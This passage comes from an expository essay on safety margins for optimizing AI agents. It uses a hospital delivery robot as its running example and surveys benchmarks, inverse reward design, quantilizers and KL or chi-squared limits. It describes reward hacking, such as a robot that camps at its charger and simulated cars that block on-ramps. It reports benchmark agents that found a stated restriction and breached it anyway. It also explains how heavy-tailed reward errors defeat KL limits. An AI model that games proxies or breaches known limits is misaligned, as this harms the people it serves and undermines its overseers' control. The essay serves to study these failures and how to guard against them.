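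The danger wasn't entirely unknown either. Wind had destroyed light suspension bridges in the 19th century, and a few months after the collapse J. K. Finch, a professor of civil engineering, wrote that engineers had forgotten this. Excell's *This week in 1941 failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* summarises a contemporary article in *The Engineer*, which explained that nobody had realised forces known to wreck shorter, lighter bridges would affect such a large one. A profession can therefore forget a constraint it once knew, and a strength requirement won't show that it is missing.

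### How optimization separates things that used to go together

The history of suspension bridges also suggests how a margin can stop protecting against dangers it doesn't name. In the late 19th century, engineers built very stiff, heavy suspension bridges. As long as strong bridges were also stiff, a strength requirement gave some protection against wind. Later designers met the requirement with lighter, narrower and more flexible decks. They used judgement and theory instead of a computer search, but the effect was similar, and the requirement no longer gave the same protection against wind.

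To add such a link to the ten-unit example, suppose each unit the system spends on the stated need also provides half a unit of the unstated one. The maximizer's original plan of 8 and 2 then provides one unit of the unstated need, which is exactly enough. Doubling the stated requirement raises that to two. The margin now protects a need that nobody stated, so the engineers' objection is right in this case.

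Now suppose there is a second way of meeting the stated need, which takes only 0.9 units of the resource per unit of need and has no side benefit. The maximizer switches to it because this raises performance from 8 to 8.2. The unstated need gets nothing, and doubling the stated requirement no longer changes that.

A margin therefore protects against unnamed harms only as long as the optimizer has no easier way to meet the stated limit that leaves those harms in place. Unlike the cauldron's weight limit, the iron rod is fairly safe in this respect, because it is hard to reduce the stress without also slowing fatigue. People can sometimes check the alternatives they know about, but a wider search may find others.

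*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example of how even a small error in a proxy may separate it from what people want. An agent can earn a large reward at its final goal, but must then wait a long time to earn more. If the proxy also gives a small reward at a stage on the way to the goal, the agent may do best by staying at that stage. Suppose the hospital robot earns 100 points for a delivery that takes 50 steps, or 2 points per step. The designers add 5 points for each step at the charger, because the robot needs charge to make deliveries. The robot then earns most by never leaving the charger. Under ordinary schedules, robots that charge regularly may well deliver more, so past records would have made the bonus look sensible.

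### Testing agents on unstated limits

The premise that an unstated constraint has no effect is weakest for AI agents built on language models. These agents may respect a limit that their instructions omit, because they have learned from text that contains many human expectations.

*BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 110 ordinary requests in nine simulated workplaces. In one task, a manager asks the agent to book a meeting with an employee about her poor performance. The whole company can read the calendar, so the agent should book the meeting without revealing its purpose there. Each agent tried every task five times. An attempt counted as safe if the agent completed the task without harm or stopped to ask the user.

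GPT-6 Astra was safe in all five attempts on 72.7% of the tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 on 37.3%, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 23.6% and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 9.1%. These totals combine limits that appeared in the workplace's documents or messages, limits that followed from comparing several records, and social norms that no record mentioned. Li and colleagues' failure counts give the following shares of tasks with at least one unsafe attempt.

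| | Written in a record (61 tasks) | Implied by the records (23 tasks) | Social norm (26 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 34% | 22% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 64% | 57% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 77% | 61% | 88% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89% | 87% | 100% |

The agents were not consistently worse at unwritten limits than at written ones, but they failed in different ways. When a record stated the limit, 71% to 79% of each agent's failures involved finding the restriction and acting against it anyway. When the limit was unwritten, an agent that failed almost always had the relevant facts but did not infer the limit from them. So writing a limit down is necessary for setting a margin, but it doesn't ensure that an agent will respect the limit.

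The percentages don't show how often agents cause harm in ordinary work, because the researchers kept only tasks on which an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, usually failed. The three columns are also hard to compare, because this selection favoured difficult tasks of every kind. GPT-5.6 Sol also judged the attempts, and in a sample it agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 90% of the time. Five safe attempts don't show that an agent is reliable on a task, since an agent that caused harm in 40% of its attempts would still be safe five times in a row about 8% of the time.

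*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 somewhat older models on 205 requests, mostly involving iPhone functions, with another language model simulating the phone. For example, when a user asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space, the agent should spare active projects and files with no backup. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met all the requirements in 48.3% of the scenarios.

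That figure includes many requirements that aren't limits, such as switching on mono sound when two people share a pair of earphones. The 56 scenarios about irreversible harm and the 46 about privacy come closer to testing unstated constraints. The best result on irreversible harm was 50%, by Claude Opus 4.5, and the best on privacy was 47.8%, by GPT-5.2-pro. GPT-5 met all the requirements in 44.9% of the 205 scenarios, but the newer GPT-5.1 did so in only 20.5%. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter also selected for difficulty, keeping only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. Their agents couldn't ask the user questions, though asking would often have been sensible.

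Other benchmarks measure breaches of stated rules. One is *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), which covers persistent agents in realistic work environments. A high breach rate would be a reason to enforce the rules better or to add a margin to them, but it wouldn't show whether an agent can recognise a limit that the rules leave out.

Researchers can test whether an agent respects unstated limits only when they already know those limits, because to grade the agent they have to write down which actions would be harmful. Good results are therefore evidence that an agent will keep to walking pace without being told, but much weaker evidence that it will account for the bacteria on its wheels, because it would have to recognise a danger that its testers had missed.

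## Margins that work without a full list of constraints

The hospital can't write down every limit its robot should stay within, but it has other evidence about them. The robot's designers chose its reward with particular corridors in mind, the porters have habits that may reflect the limits, and the nurses can answer questions. A program could infer missing limits from this evidence, and the hospital could then add a margin to them. Or the hospital could leave the limits unknown and keep the robot close to behaviour that has rarely done harm.

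### Reading a reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a stated reward as evidence of what its designers want, not as a definition of it. They assume that designers have certain test situations in mind and tend to choose a reward that makes the robot behave well there:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · V)

Here V is the true value of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in the tests, and β describes how good the designers are at choosing rewards.

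Suppose the test corridors include a stretch of carpet. The robot takes a detour if the designers penalise carpet and drives across it otherwise. If carpet matters, the detour is worth 8 points and the crossing 5. If it doesn't, the detour is still worth 8 but the crossing is worth 10. With β at 1, designers write the penalty 95% of the time if carpet matters to them and 12% of the time if it doesn't. A program that starts with even odds and observes the penalty should therefore assign an 89% probability to carpet mattering.

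Now the hospital opens a physiotherapy gym, which the test corridors didn't have. A penalty for crossing gyms wouldn't have changed the robot's behavior in the tests, so the stated reward is no evidence for or against such a penalty, and the program's odds on it don't change.

The robot then samples many reward functions that fit the evidence, finds each route's lowest total under any of them, and chooses the route whose lowest total is highest. Suppose the stated reward subtracts 1 point for each step, the corridor takes ten steps, and a shortcut takes six, two of them in the gym. A gym step may truly be worth 5 points more than an ordinary step, the same, or 5 points less, with equal probability. Taken literally, the stated reward gives the shortcut −6 and the corridor −10. Averaging over the three possibilities gives the same totals, so both methods favour the shortcut. In the worst case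 the shortcut scores −16, so the robot stays in the corridor.

The worst case depends on a reference point, because rewards have no true zero. If the program compares every option with the robot's starting position, a very uncertain robot stays where it is. If it compares them with the behaviour it expected in the tests, the robot tries to match that behaviour. The second choice worked best in a preliminary comparison by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, but they expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

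The method's tests used simulated maps of dirt, grass and targets. The designers' map had no lava, but the test maps were 5% lava. In the harder version, the robot had no feature for lava, only 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. It still avoided the lava, because lava looked different from everything in the designers' map and some of the reward functions that fitted the evidence penalised it. The protection was weaker when a classifier first sorted every square into one of the three known terrains, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

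This margin protects against a danger that nobody named, but it does so by making the robot avoid anything unfamiliar, even when it is good. If a gym step were truly worth 5 points more, the shortcut would be worth 4 points, and the cautious robot would give up 14 points by avoiding it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold, and suggest that the robot should ask the designers.

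They also warn that the method can't be expected to work unless the program considers at least one reward function close to the true one. Suppose the hospital robot's features describe the floor, the noise and the distance to patients, and every reward function it considers is a weighted sum of these. Bacteria on its wheels change none of the features. Every reward function therefore gives a trip from the isolation ward to the surgical ward the same value with or without the bacteria, so even the worst case includes no deduction for them. The reward models that all overlooked a wrong dose had the same problem.

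### Learning limits from what people do

The porters' records may reveal limits that nobody wrote down. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) assume that the reward people pursue is already known, and look for the constraints that best explain their behaviour. In their model, people choose a route with a probability proportional to e^R, where R is the route's reward. The table applies this model to four cart routes to the pharmacy.

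| Route | Reward | Expected share of trips |
|---|---|---|
| Through the chapel | 3 | 66% |
| Main corridor, walking | 2 | 24% |
| Service corridor, walking | 1 | 9% |
| Main corridor, running | −3 | 0.2% |

Suppose ten recorded trips all use the second or third option. A ban on crossing the chapel would make this record about 55,000 times as likely, so the program infers one. A ban on running would make the record only about 2% more likely, because running with a cart is exhausting and porters would hardly ever do it anyway. That is too little evidence to infer the ban. But a robot doesn't get tired, so it needs the ban on running more than any other.

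Scobee and Sastry saw a similar gap in a simulated grid, where agents had to travel from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. From 100 demonstrations, the program inferred only correct constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because no sensible agent would have made that move. People's behaviour is therefore good evidence of limits that stop them from doing what they otherwise would, but poor evidence of limits that would matter only to a different kind of agent.

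The program also needs a restricted set of hypotheses. If it could combine constraints freely, the best explanation would always be a ban on everything that nobody did in the records. Scobee and Sastry let it add one simple constraint at a time, such as a forbidden place or action, until the next one would improve the fit by less than a set threshold. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this balance between fit and size with an adjustable weight, α. A cautious designer can use either the threshold or α as a kind of margin by making the program accept constraints more readily, but it will then infer more false ones. When 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor, the program found the obstacle but also inferred three constraints that didn't exist.

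The program also cannot infer a constraint unless every demonstration respects it. If one porter hurried through the chapel even once, the program would miss the ban. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from the same method and aims to recover constraints under which the best policy respects the same limits as the expert. When this succeeds, the designers have a stated constraint that they can tighten like any other.

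### Asking about side effects

A robot can also ask the user what it may change. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018), the agent may change only those features of its surroundings that the user has explicitly permitted. This reverses the usual default, under which the agent may change anything it hasn't been told to leave alone. For example, the robot leaves the fire doors shut if nobody has thought about them.

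The robot can't ask about everything, so it chooses the question that keeps its largest possible regret small. Suppose it can ask one question and has a plan worth 4 points that changes nothing, one worth 9 that opens a fire door, and one worth 7 that moves some chairs. If it asks whether it may open the door and the answer is no, it falls back on 4 points and may have missed the 7 from moving the chairs, a regret of 3. If it asks about the chairs and the answer is no, it again falls back on 4 points but may have missed 9, a regret of 5, so it should ask about the door.

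Sometimes every plan has some side effect that the agent isn't sure is allowed. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, the same researchers look for a way to ask about as few of these side effects as possible before the agent either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

The default protects only features that are in the robot's model. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) describes an agent that dirties a rug by pushing a box across it, because its model doesn't include that effect. The protection also depends on what the nurses know. If the robot asks whether it may go from the isolation ward to the surgical ward, a nurse who hasn't thought about the wheels will probably say yes.

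A language model might have identified them, since it was trained on far more text about hospitals than one nurse has read, probably including guidance on contaminated equipment. The hospital could ask it to list ways a delivery robot might harm patients, check the list, and turn the plausible items into stated constraints with margins. This is safer than trusting an agent to apply this knowledge unprompted, because the agents in *BARC-Bench* often failed to infer an unwritten limit from facts they had.

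However, each constraint added to the list can use up slack that protected an unlisted need, as in the ten-unit example. The list also can't include dangers that appear in no text and don't follow from what the model has learned.

### Quantilizers

The second strategy doesn't require anyone to identify the danger. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents Jessica Taylor's proposal for agents that optimize less hard. In its example of the problem, a system maximizes its stock market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability that some trusted source would choose each plan. The quantilizer ranks the plans by score and picks at random from the top fraction q of that distribution.

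If the porters are the trusted source and q is 0.01, the quantilizer in effect collects the porters' plans, keeps the best-scoring 1% and draws one at random. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines the quantilizer so that plans tied at the cut-off share the remaining probability in proportion to their base probabilities.

A short calculation limits the harm. Let b(x) be the base probability of plan x, and h(x) its harm, which is never negative. The quantilizer discards the plans below the cut-off and divides the probabilities of the others by q, so it chooses x with a probability of at most b(x)/q. Adding up over all plans gives

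expected harm ≤ Σ h(x) · b(x)/q = (1/q) · (expected harm under the base distribution)

If the porters' plans cause a disaster one time in a million and q is 0.001, the quantilizer causes a disaster at most one time in a thousand. It reaches this limit only if every disastrous plan scores in the top thousandth. A maximizer has no such limit, since it would choose a disastrous plan every time if that plan scored highest.

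The hospital can use the bound without knowing what the harm is, how to measure it or which direction is safe. The bound also covers the worst case, in which the score favours exactly the harmful plans, so it addresses the problem that an optimizer tends to find weak points. But the hospital has to know that the porters' plans are rarely harmful. The next table shows the trade-off if the porters' plans have normally distributed scores.

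| q | Average score, in standard deviations above the porters' average | Highest possible risk if the base risk is 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 in 1,000 |

Each further tenfold cut in q adds less to the score and multiplies the possible risk by ten.

Repeated choices weaken the bound. If every choice carries the full risk of 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 choices is 63%, compared with 0.1% for the porters. A hospital that wants to keep the total risk over 1,000 shifts below 1% can't set q below 0.1.

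The bound weakens much faster when the harm takes several steps. Suppose a disaster requires six unusual actions in a row, and porters take each of them 10% of the time, so they complete the sequence one time in a million. A quantilizer with q at 0.1 that chooses each action separately could take all six every time, because each action may make up the whole top tenth of the options at its step. If it ranked whole sequences instead, the risk would be at most 1 in 100,000. The hospital should therefore apply q to the plan for an entire shift, but it then needs to know how likely the porters are to carry out each full plan.

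*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) uses a variant for cases where the observed reward is false in a few states. Rewards range from 0 to 1. The agent explores every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward exceeds 1 − √(false states/all states) and stays there. With 100 false states out of 10,000, the threshold is 0.9. If rewards in the other 9,900 states are evenly spread, about 990 of those states exceed the threshold, so the agent picks a false state at most about 9% of the time.

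*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises several objections to quantilizers. It is unclear where trusted distributions come from or how anyone would choose an acceptable level of risk. Lowering q tends to visibly improve performance while the risk grows, possibly until a sudden failure. A quantilizer also has no special reason to build other quantilizers, so in the cauldron example it might happen to pick a plan that delegates the work to a maximizer.

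### KL and chi-squared limits

A quantilizer never makes any plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference policy. Developers of language models usually penalise KL divergence from the reference policy instead, but a limit on KL divergence is looser for rare events. If the reference policy causes a disaster once in a million times, a KL limit of 0.1 lets the new policy cause one about 1.2% of the time, because KL divergence measures the increase on a logarithmic scale.

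The chi-squared divergence (χ²) counts the increase itself:

χ² = Σ p(x) · ( p(x)/b(x) − 1 )

where p(x) is the new policy's probability and b(x) the reference policy's. For small shifts in ordinary behaviour, χ² is about twice the KL, so a χ² limit of 0.2 is roughly as strict as a KL limit of 0.1. But it keeps the risk of the disaster below about 0.045%.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this into a guarantee about the true reward, including the parts that nobody stated. They start from the observation that people choose a proxy because it goes along with what they want in ordinary behaviour. If r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy, then

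true gain ≥ ( proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ) / r

with both gains measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. Suppose r is 0.9 and training raises the proxy by 0.4 standard deviations at a χ² of 0.25. The true reward then rises by at least 0.2. With r at 0.6, the guaranteed gain is zero. If the robot pushes on until the proxy has risen by 0.8 and χ² has reached 4, the bound is slightly negative even with r at 0.9, so the true reward may have fallen.

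The weak point is r, because measuring it requires someone to score the reference policy's behaviour by the true reward, and people will leave out harms they haven't thought of. The hospital's estimate of r would then be too high, and so would its guarantee.

Laidlaw and colleagues apply χ² to the policies' occupancy measures, the distributions of the states they visit and the actions they take there. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) normally compares only the actions. The difference mattered in a simulation of diabetes patients where the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy could give slightly less insulin each time, keeping its actions close to those of the reference policy while the patients' blood sugar drifted far outside the healthy range.

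The table gives the median true reward in five simulated tasks, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Task | Reference policy | No limit | KL limit on actions | χ² limit on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose monitoring | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
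| Language model (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a limit, every policy did much worse than the reference policy. In traffic control, for example, where the proxy was average speed, the automated cars blocked the on-ramps to keep the motorway clear. Staying close to the reference policy prevented this, although nobody had written a rule about on-ramps. For the language model, the two kinds of comparison coincide and the advantage of χ² over KL is small. The results also somewhat overstate how well all the limits work, because they use the best penalty strength for each method, and finding it required the true reward.

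### Penalties on side effects

Other methods compare the robot's effects, not its actions, with a baseline. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), by Turner and colleagues, introduced a penalty on actions that change how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals. These goals need not resemble what people want. The reasoning is that an action that greatly changes the agent's ability to pursue many of them probably also has a large effect on what people care about.

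Suppose the auxiliary goals are reaching the lift, the charger and the laundry, and the robot could earn 8, 6 and 7 points for them if it did nothing. Parking its cart across a corridor would lower these to 2, 6 and 3, an average change of 3.3. A penalty of one point per unit of change would stop the robot from doing this for a delivery worth 3 points, but a penalty of half a point per unit would not. The penalty protects patients who need the corridor only because the robot needs it too. Bacteria on the wheels don't affect where the robot can go, so it gets no penalty for carrying them.

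Choosing the size of this penalty is as hard as choosing λ in offline learning. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed value with one that the system calibrates during use, which gives formal guarantees on the rate of violations. It also allows scoring functions other than the agent's estimates of what it could achieve. This gives the reserve a measurable basis, but the calibration depends on detecting violations, so it can't correct for harms that go unnoticed.

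### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Offline learning suggests that staying near known behaviour can keep a policy within limits that its objective leaves out. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes experiments in which researchers replaced every recorded reward with zero, a random number or the negative of the true reward. In the hopping-robot task from D4RL, policies trained on the wrong rewards often did much better than the recorded behaviour, and sometimes better than policies trained on the true reward. They also kept the robot upright for longer. Similar effects appeared with several algorithms on dozens of datasets.

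This happens because of both the algorithm's pessimism and the way people collect data. Suppose rewards can lie between −1 and 1, an episode lasts ten steps, and all recorded rewards have been set to zero. Suppose also that someone stopped the recording whenever the robot fell. A complete record is worth 0. A record that ends after four steps leaves six steps without data, and a very pessimistic algorithm values each of them at −1, or −6 in total. The algorithm therefore prefers actions that lead to complete records, in which the robot didn't fall.

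In effect, the algorithm solves a constrained problem whose only constraint is to stay within the data in the long run. *Survival Instinct* proves that this leads to good behaviour if the data have a "positive bias", meaning that every policy that stays within the data and scores well under the wrong reward is also nearly optimal under the true one. Under the same kind of pessimism, the robot stays safe whatever the reward if the records contain only safe states.

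This suggests that the hospital can set limits by choosing which records to use, for example by keeping only walking-pace trips. But more varied data can reduce the protection. A few hundred test runs at high speed would help a robot with a correct reward, but they would also bring high speeds within the data, where a robot with a faulty reward could choose them. The bias can also be harmful. If the porters in the records always took the noisy route, the data would steer the robot past the ward even if its reward were correct.

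### Rare, enormous errors

A limit on average departure may not prevent rare, extreme departures. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL limit can fail completely if a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

Suppose the chance that an ordinary answer scores above t, because of an error, is 1/t². Two policies could exploit this:

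| | Above 1,000 points | Above 1,000,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| Share of such answers under the reference policy | 1 in a million | 1 in a trillion |
| Share under the new policy | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Rise in average score | about 20 points | about 20 points |
| KL from the reference policy | 0.08 | 0.00015 |
| χ² from the reference policy | about 100 | about 100 |

A policy that favors even rarer answers can gain the same 20 points with a KL arbitrarily close to zero. It answers almost exactly as the reference policy does, and its true quality hardly changes. A χ² limit is harder to defeat, since both policies have the same χ². It can still fail, but only if the scores have an infinite standard deviation. A quantilizer with q at 0.001 would rule out both policies, because they make some answers at least 10,000 times as likely as the reference policy does.

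When errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the opposite happens, and the best policy's true quality rises without limit as developers relax the KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found scores consistent with light tails. They also searched for text sequences that the larger model would overrate. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have raised the score by only about 0.02 points, at a KL of 13.35.

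So this failure may not affect reward models like these. But they searched only a tiny part of the possible texts, and they think errors in practice do depend on quality, in which case the favourable guarantee doesn't hold. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training from human feedback has worked. Capping the reward would prevent the heavy-tailed failure, but a trading program with capped rewards would be penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

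### When the reference policy is an imitation

Nobody knows the porters' true action probabilities, so the reference policy is a model that predicts what they would do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that staying close to such a model doesn't keep a system close to the people the model imitates. Suppose the porters never enter an operating theatre during surgery, but the model gives this a probability of 0.1% because its training data don't rule it out. A robot that copies the model exactly has zero KL divergence from the model but infinite KL divergence from the porters.

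The gap is widest in new situations. A good predictor should give some probability to many ways people might act in circumstances it has never seen, especially simple ones such as maximizing the reward. The proof concerns an idealised predictor that gives some weight to every computable explanation, and more to shorter ones. One such explanation is that porters behave as recorded until the first power cut and maximize the robot's reward from then on. If this takes 20 more bits to describe than ordinary porter behaviour, it gets about a millionth of the weight, and no record from before a power cut can lower that share. A robot could therefore switch to maximizing at a total KL of about 14 nats, which is 0.00014 per action over a working life of 100,000 actions.

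More records help very little, because they only rule out events that have already happened, and simple events without precedent keep turning up. The researchers compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after enormous amounts of driving.

The theorem describes an ideal that real models only approximate. Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model with a KL penalty for diverging from Mixtral, an open model, and found that the trained model exploited Mixtral's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour. They called the result bad but not catastrophic and considered 2024 systems too weak to show the predicted failure precisely.

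As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, so that the robot avoids anything the porters might not do. In theory this restores the protection, but the exact version requires too much computation to run, so they could not test it. Asking for help also makes the method depend on people again. When the power fails for the first time, the robot stops and asks, and a nurse has to know the right answer.

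### Unsafe habits and lost discoveries

A robot that imitates the porters perfectly is still only as safe as they are. If their carts already spread bacteria on 5% of shifts, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 may do so on up to 50%. The hospital might wrongly put the porters' risk at one in a million because no one has traced an infection to a cart. A robot may also make a tolerable habit harmful by repeating it more often. A porter who passes an isolation ward twice a shift may do little harm, while a robot that makes the same trip forty times does much more. Designers can account for this by comparing whole shifts instead of single trips, but only if they notice that the number of trips matters.

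The protection also makes the hospital less likely to use good ideas that porters rarely have. The limit applies to good and bad departures alike because nobody has specified which are which. Suppose a clever delivery plan would save lives, but a porter would think of it only once in ten million times. A quantilizer can choose it with a probability of one half only if q is at most 0.0000002. At that setting, the bound for a disaster with a base risk of one in a million exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

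The hospital can extend the known behaviour gradually. It could try the new plan under supervision for a few weeks and add those shifts to the records if nothing goes wrong. However, it might miss infections that appear weeks later on another ward.
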